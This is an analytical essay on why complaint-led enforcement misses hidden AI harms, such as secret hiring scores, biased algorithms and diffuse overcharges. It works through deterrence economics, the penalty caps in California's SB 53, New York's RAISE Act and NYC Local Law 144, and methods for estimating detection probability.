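# Enforcing AI rules when most harms are never discovered by the people harmed

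## How enforcement usually starts, and why AI harms slip past it

Enforcing AI rules means finding out when a company or public body breaks a law that covers its AI systems, and making it face consequences. Some of these laws are new and specific to AI. Many are older statutes on discrimination, privacy, credit reports and consumer deception, which apply whether or not a computer is involved. The laws bind both developers (the companies that build AI models) and deployers (the companies and agencies that use them).

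Much enforcement is complaint-led, meaning that the authority acts mainly when someone affected complains. This is cheap, and it works fairly well for a car crash or an unpaid wage, because the injured person is the first to know. But AI systems also cause many undiscovered harms, which the victim never learns of or never connects with a broken rule or with AI. A complaint-led system has no way to start investigating these harms.

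### The chain from violation to changed behaviour

Five steps lie between a violation and any change in the violator's behaviour. Someone has to notice the violation and report it to a regulator, a lawyer or a court. An investigator has to gather the facts and then prove the breach. Finally, a court or agency has to impose a penalty large enough to change how the violator and others watching behave.

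Each step depends on the one before, so the chances multiply. Suppose victims notice one violation in ten and report half of those, and the regulator investigates half the reports and wins a penalty in half its investigations. Then 1.25% of violations end in a penalty. If the regulator hired enough staff to investigate every report, the figure would rise to 2.5%. If victims noticed every violation, it would rise to 12.5%. The chance that someone finds and penalises a given violation is the detection probability (p). A company deciding whether to comply has as much reason to care about p as about the size of the fine.

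Usually the victim has to notice the harm. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) described how a dispute develops from an injury that nobody has perceived. The injured person must recognise the injury (naming), then hold somebody responsible (blaming), then ask that party for a remedy (claiming). Most injuries drop out early in this process, and the three scholars thought naming might be the critical step. Their example was shipyard workers with asbestosis, who assumed that anyone would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. The workers began to claim compensation only when they stopped assuming this. Kritzer, who built a theory of litigation on this work, calls the first hurdle the "recognition barrier".

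Legal reforms such as waiving court fees and funding legal aid help only people who already know that someone has wronged them. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that such reforms might even widen inequality, since the people who get as far as a dispute tend to be better placed already.

An AI system's harms are not necessarily more likely to be discovered because it affects more people. A single hiring tool can process millions of applicants, and one who notices an injury is enough to start a case, but whatever hides the injury from one applicant generally hides it from all of them.

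### Who enforces, and for what purpose

In private enforcement, private parties, usually the victims, sue. In public enforcement, state agencies investigate and punish. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, explain the division by who has information about the injurer. Victims who know who injured them have a reason to sue, because they may win damages, and their suits bring what they know into the legal system. When victims don't know, society may need public investigators, as it does for most crimes and for many violations of environmental and safety rules.

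By this reasoning, undiscovered AI harms belong with public agencies, but an agency that waits for complaints is no better placed than a court to address them. Unlike a burglary victim, who can call the police, an applicant kept off a shortlist by a secret score doesn't know there is anything to report.

Enforcement also serves two purposes, compensating victims for their losses and deterring violations by making them unprofitable. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2003) treats these separately, first asking how liability affects the care people take and only later turning to the compensation of victims. Deterrence, unlike compensation, doesn't require a known victim, because a fine paid to the treasury costs the violator as much as damages of the same size. Enforcement can therefore deter violations whose victims are never identified, provided that someone other than the victims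 finds the violations.

There is a real argument for waiting until harm appears. Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, uses a stylised model to show that a rule which courts apply only after an accident costs less to enforce than regulation, because nobody spends money checking people who did no damage. The saving depends on the harm coming to light. In an earlier paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell had already counted the chance that an injurer never faces suit among four considerations in choosing between lawsuits and direct regulation. (The others are who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, and administrative cost.)

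### Five ways a harm stays undiscovered

**The injury is hidden.** The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleges that in 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave an outside company access to nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data, in breach of its own privacy policy. The recipient was Clarifai, a facial recognition company, according to the OECD's *OkCupid Settles FTC Case Over Unauthorized Sharing of User Photos* (2026). Users lost no money and saw no change in the app. A news story later revealed that Clarifai had the data, and OkCupid denied any involvement with the company. Even after the story, enforcement took years. Global Dating Insights reported that the FTC opened an investigation in 2019 and settled in March 2026 with no admission of wrongdoing. The settlement included no fine because the FTC lacks the power to impose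 one for this type of violation.

**People can know they were harmed without knowing that AI was involved.** A rejected job applicant knows about the rejection, but may not know that software scored the application. In January 2026 two applicants sued Eightfold AI, which sells candidate-ranking tools to large employers. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that the company used hidden AI to gather information about applicants, much of it inaccurate, and to score them from 0 to 5. It also alleges that the tool labelled people, such as "team player" or "introvert", before any human read the application, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The plaintiffs' main point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), is that applicants had no opportunity to correct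 errors in these reports. The case was in federal court in California as of April 2026. Whoever wins, applicants can't dispute a score without knowing that it exists.

A right to know that AI was used would help, but not everyone has one. New York City requires employers to tell applicants about certain automated hiring tools. By contrast, *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance documents, including North Carolina legislation, found none in effect that gave affected people an AI-specific right to learn that AI was used, to challenge its role or to have an error corrected.

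**Some bias is visible only when many cases are compared.** Lu (2024), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, describes a risk-prediction algorithm that hospitals used to pick out patients who needed extra treatment. It passed over Black patients in poor health. Each of these patients could see only their own decision, which would look the same whether the software was biased or merely mistaken. The bias appears when someone compares many patients by race and state of health. In some cases, it can't be shown for any individual even then. In an example from Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation*, statistics might establish that a content moderation algorithm discriminated against Black creators as a group, while no particular creator could prove that a given post would otherwise have stayed up. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*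 (2025) concludes that reports from individuals must be pooled before anyone can act on them.

**Each loss is too small to pursue.** Suppose pricing software unlawfully adds $3 a month to the bills of two million customers. Each customer loses $36 a year, and the company gains $72 million. This is a diffuse harm, one spread over so many people that none loses enough to pursue it. The customers may well notice the extra $3, but they have no reason to spend time finding out whether it broke a rule. An individual's loss can even be so small that the law doesn't recognise it. Wilf-Townsend thinks it plausible that many copyright holders could not link their work to any of an AI company's revenue, even though their works together account for much of it.

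**The rule guards against a risk that has not yet injured anyone.** Suppose a law requires developers to test each new model for its ability to help make weapons, and one developer skips the tests. If nothing goes wrong, there is no victim. Polinsky and Shavell discuss a similar case in which a chemical company uses a substandard storage tank, and the state can either punish the use of the tank or wait for a spill. Punishing the dangerous act requires a much smaller fine. If skipping the tests creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 billion in damage, a fine of $10 million that is certain to be imposed matches the expected harm. A fine imposed only after the disaster would have to be the full $10 billion, which the company may not have. The drawbacks of punishing the act are that expected harm can be hard to calculate and that an inspector has to find a bad tank that has not leaked.

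Court records partly fit this picture. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 559 US federal court opinions in which AI was central to the dispute. In 217 of them, AI was merely a tool in the legal process, for example when a party filed documents that a chatbot had written. Of the remaining 342, 135 concerned intellectual property, 86 concerned consumer protection, and only 22 concerned discrimination or similar unfairness. The study found no litigation on safety and certification. The imbalance may be partly because a company that owns a patent knows what it owns and can look for copies. Yu and colleagues stress another reason, which is that existing statutes recognise some harms and not others. Federal opinions also leave out state court cases and most cases that settle early.

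Regulators do better with incidents that are already public. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found that 357 recorded AI incidents, about a third of those it studied, were formally investigated, and government bodies led 220 of the investigations. But someone has to notice an incident before it can be recorded, so the other two thirds don't measure undiscovered harm. Estimating that requires a base rate from another source. Felstiner and colleagues illustrated the method with a hypothetical population near a source of radiation. If the dose is expected to give 30% of people cancer and only 10% know they are ill, then two thirds of the victims are unaware. For a hiring tool, the equivalent data would be the scores and outcomes of the whole applicant pool, which the companies under suspicion usually hold.

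### Deliberate concealment and slow accumulation

In *Incognito Consumer Harm*, the legal scholar Yunsieg Kim (2026) defines such harm as "consumer-facing wrongdoing designed to remain unnoticed by most victims". Kim's examples are a robot vacuum cleaner that covertly records video inside homes, a browser extension that records everything its users do online, and a dating app that keeps the photo IDs it promised to delete. Victims do not complain about any of these, so lawyers get no clients and regulators get no reports. Agencies also do not routinely audit products for concealed design choices. Kim argues that such practices come to light mostly through leaks, hacks and whistleblowers.

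Kim points out that even scholars who describe harms as invisible often propose procedural reforms, bans or enhanced damages, all of which assume that somebody has already detected the violation. Tripling the damages for secret recording changes little if nobody finds the recordings. This goes slightly too far as a general rule, since a bigger penalty adds some deterrence whenever there is any chance of discovery, but Kim is right that detection has to come first. Kim also argues that discovering a violation is not enough, because courts often decline to treat a concealed risk or a loss of control over one's data as an injury.

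The definition covers only harms that are hidden by design, so it is narrower than the problem. A biased hospital algorithm can go unnoticed even if nobody hid anything, because patients do not see one another's files.

In *Regulating AI Harms* (*Florida Law Review*, 2026), Lu attributes the difficulty to three features of algorithmic harm. It is everywhere, so people can hardly avoid exposure. It is intangible, often affecting privacy, autonomy or equality without any immediate loss of money or health. It also accumulates. A tracking app that collects a little data seems harmless, but data brokers can combine the records of many apps and websites into a detailed picture of a person's life. No single instance of collection seems worth a complaint, and by the time the combined harm is serious, the victim cannot trace it to a cause. Lu also links such harms to mental illness in teenagers and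 to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but those claims are much harder to establish, and the argument about accumulation does not depend on them.

Lu proposes impact assessments, individual rights to opt in or out of AI systems, and duties to disclose AI use and its expected harms. Kim's objection applies to some of these measures. A right to opt out does little for people who do not know about the system, and Lu recognises this by making the other measures depend on disclosure. A disclosure duty works well when a company never thought to mention its AI, but a company that is hiding something can leave it out of the disclosure too, and then somebody has to detect the omission.

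### Who could notice instead of the victim

Four kinds of detector do not depend on victims knowing they were harmed. An insider is an employee or contractor who sees the practice at work. A tester is a person or synthetic profile that uses a service to find out whether it breaks a rule. An inspector is an official, or an auditor with similar access, who can demand records. A log is an automatic record of what a system did. The table shows what each could detect in principle.

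| Why the harm is undiscovered | Insider | Tester | Inspector | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden injury | Yes | Only if the product leaves an outside trace, such as network traffic | Yes | Yes, if it covers data transfers |
| Hidden AI | Yes | Sometimes, by inference | Yes | Yes |
| Visible only in comparison | Only with access to many people's outcomes | Yes, with matched profiles | Yes, with the full set of decisions | Yes, if combined with data on race, sex or age |
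| Losses too small to pursue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk with no injury yet | Yes | For a released model's behaviour, but not for skipped tests | Yes | Yes, if it covers testing |

Testers and insiders can each find harms that the other would usually miss. A tester can send an employer two applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, which no single applicant can do and few employees would think to do. But a tester can't learn that a dating app kept a photo ID on its own servers, while an engineer there might know it through ordinary work.

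The inspector's column looks the best, but inspectors still have to decide which company to visit, and without complaints they have less information to guide that choice. Logs are useful only if someone chooses to record the right events and someone else reads them, and the company under scrutiny often controls both. Logs matter most for AI agents, which take actions such as purchases or code changes with little step-by-step human direction, because there may be no human witness to what an agent did.

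## Penalties when few violations are caught

A regulator that catches one violation in fifty can, in principle, make up for the other forty-nine by multiplying the fine for the one it catches by fifty. Economists have worked out this reasoning, and it can be used to test whether a statute's maximum fine is large enough to deter violations. The maximum fines in two new state laws on advanced AI fall far short.

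### How large a fine has to be

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. The offence is a gamble. With probability p the offender keeps the gain G but pays a fine F, and with probability 1 − p the offender keeps the gain and pays nothing. The average result is

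p(G − F) + (1 − p)G = G − pF.

A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about this average, will break the rule whenever its gain, G, is greater than p times the penalty, F. The deterrence condition is therefore pF ≥ G. F covers everything the violator loses by getting caught, including any profit a court takes back.

The deterrence condition gives the fine that stops a violation, but it doesn't account for how much harm the violation does. In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) set the fine at h/p, where h is the harm. The expected fine is then p × h/p = h, so a company goes ahead only if it gains more than everyone else loses. In their example, an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch a quarter of offenders, so the fine should be $4,000. The basic formula for this multiplier rule goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. The rule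 counts the violator's gain as a benefit to society, which seems wrong for something like racial discrimination. Polinsky and Shavell note that leaving such gains out would justify higher penalties and more enforcement.

Suppose a company gains $2 million from a violation that does $3 million of harm, and the chance of being caught is 2%. Deterring the company takes a fine of $2 million / 0.02, or $100 million. The multiplier rule gives $3 million / 0.02, or $150 million.

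The larger figure leaves more room for error. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003) gives the example of an act that brings the violator $1,000 and does $1 million of harm. If the penalty is meant to equal the gain, and the court estimates the gain at $950, the violator still profits by $50, so the penalty would not deter the violation. Similarly, a regulator that estimated the company's $2 million gain at $1.9 million would set the fine at $95 million, and the violation would still be profitable. A $150 million fine would deter the company even if p were 1.4%.

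If deterrence depends only on pF, the probability of detection times the fine, the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and fine them heavily, because investigators cost money and raising fines costs almost nothing. Polinsky and Shavell show that a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection deters a risk-neutral offender as well as a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance. Becker thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few criminals but punished them severely.

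Larger fines may not fully make up for a lower chance of punishment. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of punishment deters more than its severity, and US data on serious crimes generally fitted that view. In Becker's model, this means that offenders like risk, so a 2% chance of a $100 million fine deters them less than a 50% chance of a $4 million fine, although the expected fine is $2 million in both cases. Companies may not share this attitude to risk. Craswell adds in *Deterrence and Damages* (1999) that a company responds to what it believes its chance of punishment to be. If a regulator doubles its detection rate, deterrence doesn't increase until companies notice.

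### Maximum fines in three AI laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers of advanced AI models to publish safety documents, follow their own safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the statutory text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). The RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations*. In both states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties.

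A $1 million fine won't deter a developer that gains $2 million by skipping a required step, even if detection is certain. With a 2% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $20,000, and the actual fine would have to be $100 million for the expected fine to equal the gain. To reach that total, the attorney general would have to prove 100 separate violations under SB 53, or 34 under the RAISE Act. That would be hard, because the laws penalise things like a missing document, a false statement or an unreported incident, and the penalty sections do not count each day or each affected person separately. A developer that gets caught may also lose customers or face lawsuits, but after a single $1 million fine, those losses would have to come to $99 million to make up the rest.

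Legislators considered larger fines. The RAISE Act originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. An analysis by the California State Assembly records a similar cut to SB 53, which started with a $10 million maximum. The $10 million maximums would have failed the test too, since 2% of $10 million is only $200,000. An earlier California bill would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If the computing had cost $1 billion, a first violation could have brought a $100 million fine.

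Both laws reserve these penalties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). If the expected fine is $20,000, a violation that raises the chance of a $1 billion disaster by more than one in 50,000 causes expected harm to the public greater than the fine.

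New York City's law on automated hiring tools has much smaller fines but counts violations differently. The city's Administrative Code (*§ 20-872 Penalties*) sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give a candidate a required notice. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that the total has no cap.

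Suppose an employer uses a tool unlawfully for 250 days and screens 100,000 applicants without telling them. At $1,500 per violation, the penalty is $375,000 if violations are counted by the day and $150 million if each applicant's missing notice counts as one. The larger figure is the same as under the multiplier rule in the earlier example. But the employer may not pay the top rate. The Rules of the City of New York's *§ 6-81 Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* sets penalties of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 after that, and it defines later violations based on an earlier guilty plea, finding or settlement within two years. An employer facing its first case might therefore pay $375 per applicant, or $37.5 million in all.

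| Penalty | Total | Expected cost if p = 2% | p needed to deter a $2 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $20,000 | Impossible |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $20,000 | Impossible |
| RAISE Act, one later violation | $3 million | $60,000 | 67% |
| New York City, 250 days at $1,500 | $375,000 | $7,500 | Impossible |
| New York City, 100,000 notices at $375 | $37.5 million | $750,000 | 5.3% |
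| New York City, 100,000 notices at $1,500 | $150 million | $3 million | 1.3% |

Counting violations by person suits diffuse harm because the fine grows with the number of people affected. It also makes the deterrence condition easy to apply. With p at 2%, a fine of $1,500 per applicant deters any violation that gains the employer less than $30 per applicant, and a fine of $375 deters one that gains less than $7.50. The employer in the example gains $20 per applicant, so only the $1,500 fine would deter it. But counting by person helps only with missing notices. An employer that sends every notice but uses a tool without the required bias audit pays by the day, however many people apply.

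### Why fines cannot rise without limit

A company can't pay more than it has. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) therefore caps the fine at the violator's wealth in its model, and finds too little deterrence whenever that wealth is less than the harm. If the chance of being caught is 2%, a start-up with $10 million in assets faces an expected loss of at most $200,000, however large the statutory fine. Becker concluded that where the harm exceeds an offender's resources, the state has to add prison or some other punishment to the fine.

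Large AI companies can pay more, but they have other protections. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) lists several reasons why corporate fines tend to be too low. Limited liability and bankruptcy restrict what the state can collect. Officials worry that a very large fine will hurt employees and other innocent people, and politicians may shield companies they consider important. A well-funded company can also make a case too expensive for the government to pursue.

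Admati and colleagues then model what happens inside a company when fines go up. A manager divides effort between a socially beneficial activity and a harmful one, and the company designs the manager's pay to maximise profit after fines. Shareholders want the manager to pursue the harmful activity as long as it remains profitable. If the government starts fining managers personally, the company can give them more shares or insure them against the fine. These changes can undo much, and sometimes all, of the effect of a higher fine. Discounts for companies that report themselves can also backfire by making misconduct cheaper.

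The model assumes that enforcement is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable, so it isn't an argument against a fine that meets the deterrence condition. But it suggests that raising a fine from $1 million to $10 million may achieve very little when deterrence requires $100 million. Polinsky and Shavell see a role for prison in such cases, because the worst a company can threaten its own staff with is a pay cut or dismissal.

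A harsher penalty can also make conviction less likely, since, as Becker noted, judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. Settlements weaken deterrence too, because a company agrees to settle only if it expects to do better than at trial.

Wrongful findings are a stronger reason for restraint. Suppose a regulator examines 2% of companies and fines violators an amount F, but wrongly clears 10% of the guilty companies it examines and wrongly fines 10% of the innocent ones. A violator's expected fine is then 1.8% of F, and an innocent company's is 0.2% of F. Obeying the law therefore reduces a company's expected fine by only 1.6% of F, so the fine needed to deter a $2 million gain rises from $100 million without errors to $125 million with them. At that level, each innocent company faces an expected loss of $250,000. In Polinsky and Shavell's general formula,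 a company violates the law when its gain exceeds (1 − e₁ − e₂)pF, where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and p is the chance of an examination. They add that law-abiding people often far outnumber violators, so even a small risk to each of them can justify a much lower fine.

Companies that fear a wrongful finding will take excessive precautions to avoid one. An employer might abandon a lawful hiring tool that treats applicants more fairly than its managers do, because a mistaken judgment would be ruinous. The problem is less serious when the rule is clear. Craswell points out that if a company can be sure of escaping liability by meeting a clear standard, the penalty could in theory be infinite without causing excess caution. A company can easily prove that it published a document or sent a notice, so high fines for failing to do so carry little risk of causing excess caution. It is much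 harder for a company to be sure it has taken "reasonable" precautions against a poorly understood risk, and the same fine could frighten companies away from useful work.

Finally, if a lesser wrong already carries the maximum penalty, the law gives the violator no added reason to avoid a worse one. A kidnapper who faces the same sentence either way has no legal incentive to spare the victim's life. A dating app that already faces the largest possible fine for keeping photo IDs it promised to delete faces no further fine for selling them. Penalties have to rise with the harm to preserve the incentive to avoid worse violations, which economists call marginal deterrence.

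Low caps create the same problem. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both scale penalties by severity, but if only 2% of violations are caught, the multiplier rule sets the fine at the full $1 million once a violation's expected harm reaches $20,000. The fine cannot rise any further for more harmful violations. Investigators can partly compensate by working harder on the worst violations, because a higher chance of detection raises the expected penalty just as a larger fine would. They cannot do this when a single inspection would uncover minor and serious violations alike.

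### Craswell's critique of the multiplier

The multiplier rule assumes that p stays the same however a company behaves. Craswell shows what happens if careful companies are less likely to be punished than careless ones, using the example of a factory with a 1% chance of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The factory can alter its operations so that a leak would do only $5 million of damage, which reduces the expected harm from $60,000 to $50,000. The change is worth making if it costs less than $10,000.

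If the factory's chance of liability after a leak is 25% whether or not it makes the change, making the change lowers its expected payments from $15,000 to $12,500. That $2,500 saving is too little incentive, and multiplying damages by four fixes the problem. But if a court or regulator goes easier on a factory that has made the change, so that its chance of liability falls to 10%, its expected payments fall from $15,000 to $5,000. The factory then saves $10,000, exactly the right amount, without a multiplier. Multiplying every award by four would raise the saving to $40,000, and the factory would spend far too much on precautions.

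| Chance of liability after the change (25% before it) | Saving with ordinary damages | Multiplier that gives the right incentive |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2,500 | 4 |
| 20% | $5,000 | 2 |
| 10% | $10,000 | 1 |
| 5% | $12,500 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the best penalty is less than the harm done, even though most leaks go unpunished. A court could apply the traditional rule by calculating a separate multiplier for each defendant, but then the careful factory, with a 10% chance of liability, would pay $50 million per leak while the careless one paid $24 million. Few if any legal systems do this. US antitrust law, for example, triples damages for every defendant.

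Craswell's argument is correct, but it applies mainly to conduct that comes in degrees, where even a careful company faces some liability. It does not change the condition for deterrence. When a company can avoid liability by sending a legally required notice, the fine only has to be large enough to make skipping the notice unprofitable.

The argument also needs p to fall when companies behave better. With hidden AI harms, p may depend less on how careful a company is than on how well it hides what it does. In that case, larger fines make concealment more valuable. If deleting some records reduces p from 2% to 1%, it saves a violator $1 million in expected penalties when the fine is $100 million, and $1.5 million when the fine is $150 million. Becker observed that offenders spend money on planning, lawyers, appeals and even bribes to avoid conviction. A penalty for concealment therefore has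 to outweigh what the concealment saves. SB 53 penalises false and misleading statements, but it caps those penalties at $1 million, the same as for every other violation.

### Punitive damages for undetected and uninsurable harm

Courts can apply the multiplier in private lawsuits through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Craswell notes that several US judges have recognised low detection as a possible reason to award them. If a company's pricing software unlawfully takes $36 from each customer and one customer in fifty finds out and sues, each successful customer would receive $36 in compensation and $1,764 in punitive damages. The total of $1,800 is fifty times the $36 loss, so the company would pay for all the harm it did.

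This works only if the court has a good estimate of p, and the lawsuit may change p. News of the first award could prompt the other forty-nine customers to sue. If each of them also received $1,800, the company would pay fifty times the harm.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a law review article, proposes a more ambitious use of punitive damages because nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. Human extinction would leave no one to sue, and a much smaller disaster could bankrupt the company responsible and exceed what any insurer would cover. A company that expects to pay only for the accidents it can afford will take too much risk.

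The proposed solution is to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller, related accident reaches court. Suppose an AI system causes a $10 million accident, and the conduct behind it also carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million, so the court would add $100 million in punitive damages to the $10 million in compensation. The proposal also calls for strict liability, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, and for compulsory insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. Developers would then have to persuade an insurer to cover a system before they could train or deploy it.

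Current US law limits punitive damages to malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent exists for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. The article's proposal to do so would probably need legislation, according to its summary. Punitive damages for undetected harm would be a much smaller step, because courts already award them when a defendant has harmed many people who are unlikely to sue successfully.

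One good objection in the comments was that a company might cause a catastrophe without any smaller accident first, or might become too powerful for a court to restrain before the case was over. According to the reply, the scheme would indeed work poorly if company leaders expect such warnings to be rare. A subtler problem, raised in the reply to another comment, is that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the catastrophic risk. The suggested remedy is for courts to award more when the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the larger danger. That would require measuring the connection, and it's hard to see how a jury could do so with any confidence.

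The scheme also depends on somebody discovering the smaller accident and tracing it to an AI system. According to the summary, many AI harms will be traceable in this way. That is plausible for a crash or a cyberattack, but much less so for a biased score or a secret transfer of data. If only one accident in ten leads to a successful lawsuit, the $110 million in the example would have to be multiplied by ten, and the company might again be unable to pay.

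### Estimating p when undetected cases are unseen

All these calculations need a value for p. Researchers can't measure it directly because they can't count undetected violations, so they have looked for indirect evidence and found it mostly in corporate fraud and price-fixing.

Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies when the Enron scandal brought it down. Its former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short-sellers all had reason to check them for similar fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses this extra scrutiny as a natural experiment. It compares how often fraud came to light at former Andersen clients and at other companies, counting only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, too early for the scrutiny to have deterred them.

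Suppose fraud emerged at 9% of former Andersen clients and at 3% of other companies. If both groups had cheated equally often, ordinary scrutiny would have found at most a third of the fraud at the other companies. The share would be lower if some fraud at the former Andersen clients also stayed hidden.

The actual ratio varied with the type of misconduct. It was 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors detected, 0.34 for accounting restatements, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission took action over accounts. Dyck and colleagues settled on 0.33 as their best estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. Combining this with the frauds that did come to light, they estimated that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. (These are alleged frauds, because the cases settled before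 a court ruled on intent.)

The main assumption is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier studies had found that its clients restated their accounts no more often than similar companies. How Andersen ended still raises doubts, but its conviction was for obstructing justice and was overturned on appeal. If its clients did cheat more, the method would overestimate how much fraud normally goes undetected.

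How long price-fixing cartels last is another clue. If every cartel faces the same chance of detection each year, and only detection ends it, then the average cartel's life in years is one divided by that chance. An average of eight years implies a 12.5% chance each year. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, applied this idea to US Department of Justice cases and estimated that the authorities have at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a given conspiracy each year. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019), in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, used the same model and got 10.7%. They also report Combe and colleagues' estimate of about 13% for the European Union.

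These figures are probably too high, because the model counts every cartel's end as a detection and many cartels fall apart on their own. The data also include only detected cartels, which may differ from the rest. Harrington and Wei, whose work García-Verdugo and colleagues review, found this second bias to be modest. The average length of detected cartels could overstate the true average by up to 10% or understate it by up to 15%.

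Ormosi borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose researchers catch, tag and release 100 fish, then later catch 50 from the same lake and find that 10 have tags. A fifth of the second catch is tagged, so the lake probably holds about 500 fish. Ormosi applied this to companies, counting a company as tagged once the authorities had caught it in a cartel and as recaught if they caught it again. For European Commission cases from 1985 to 2009, the estimated annual probability of detection was mostly between 10% and 20%. This is also an upper limit, since it comes from detected companies.

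Park and colleagues criticised the method for assuming that companies do not alternate between collusion and honest competition. They used their own statistical model to estimate the chance of being penalised in the United States from 1970 to 2009, and put it at between 9% and 23% a year. The chance of being penalised is closer to what p means in the deterrence condition.

The cartel figures are annual, so they are not directly comparable with the one-third estimate for fraud. At 13% a year, a cartel that runs for six years has a 57% chance of being detected. To deter a continuing violation, the fine must be at least the annual gain divided by the annual chance of detection. If that chance is 20%, the fine must be at least five times the annual gain.

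Random audits need fewer assumptions. Suppose 50,000 employers use hiring software, and a regulator examines 1,000 of them at random and finds violations at 200. About 10,000 employers are then breaking the law. If the regulator penalised 50 employers in the previous year, p, the share of violators penalised, was about 0.5%. The main assumption is that the auditors find every violation at the companies they examine. If they miss half of the violators, there are about 20,000 in total and p is about 0.25%.

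The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed detection-controlled estimation to correct for violations that inspectors miss. It fits two equations together, one for whether a violation occurs and one for whether an inspector finds it. Suppose two inspectors visit similar sites, and one reports violations at 20% of them and the other at 10%. If the sites were assigned at random, the second inspector is probably missing at least half of the violations. The method works only if some factors, such as an inspector's skill, affect detection without affecting the violations themselves. If the stricter inspector was sent to the worse sites, the estimate will be wrong. Dyck and colleagues describe related models of corporate fraud, which separate a company's tendency to cheat from its chance of being caught.

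None of these figures comes from AI rules, and the 2% in the worked example is an assumption. But the fines in the new state laws look too small even if detection were much better. If p were 33%, as Dyck and colleagues estimate for fraud, it would still take a fine of about $6 million to deter a violation that gains a company $2 million. The true p for hidden AI harms is probably lower, because auditors, short-sellers and shareholders' lawyers look for fraud at large public companies, and nobody comparable looks for violations on behalf of a rejected job applicant.

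The cartel methods would be hard to apply to AI laws for some time. They rely on decades of cases, while SB 53 is less than a year old and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. Something like the Andersen experiment could happen sooner. If a leak exposed one hiring-software vendor, researchers could compare the violations that then emerged among its customers with those known at other employers. New York City could audit a random sample of employers now. The audit would quickly show how many fail to send notices, but finding biased tools would take more work because the auditors would also need each employer's scores and outcomes.

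## Relying on complaints and lawsuits from the people affected

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city has enforced it mainly by waiting for complaints. It received two complaints in two years, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). Academics and state auditors have examined the law, so there is some evidence on whether applicants stayed silent because they didn't know about violations or because the city made it hard to complain.

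### Employers decide whether the law covers them

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in New York City must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they will use the tool.

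The audit calculates impact ratios. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. US discrimination lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

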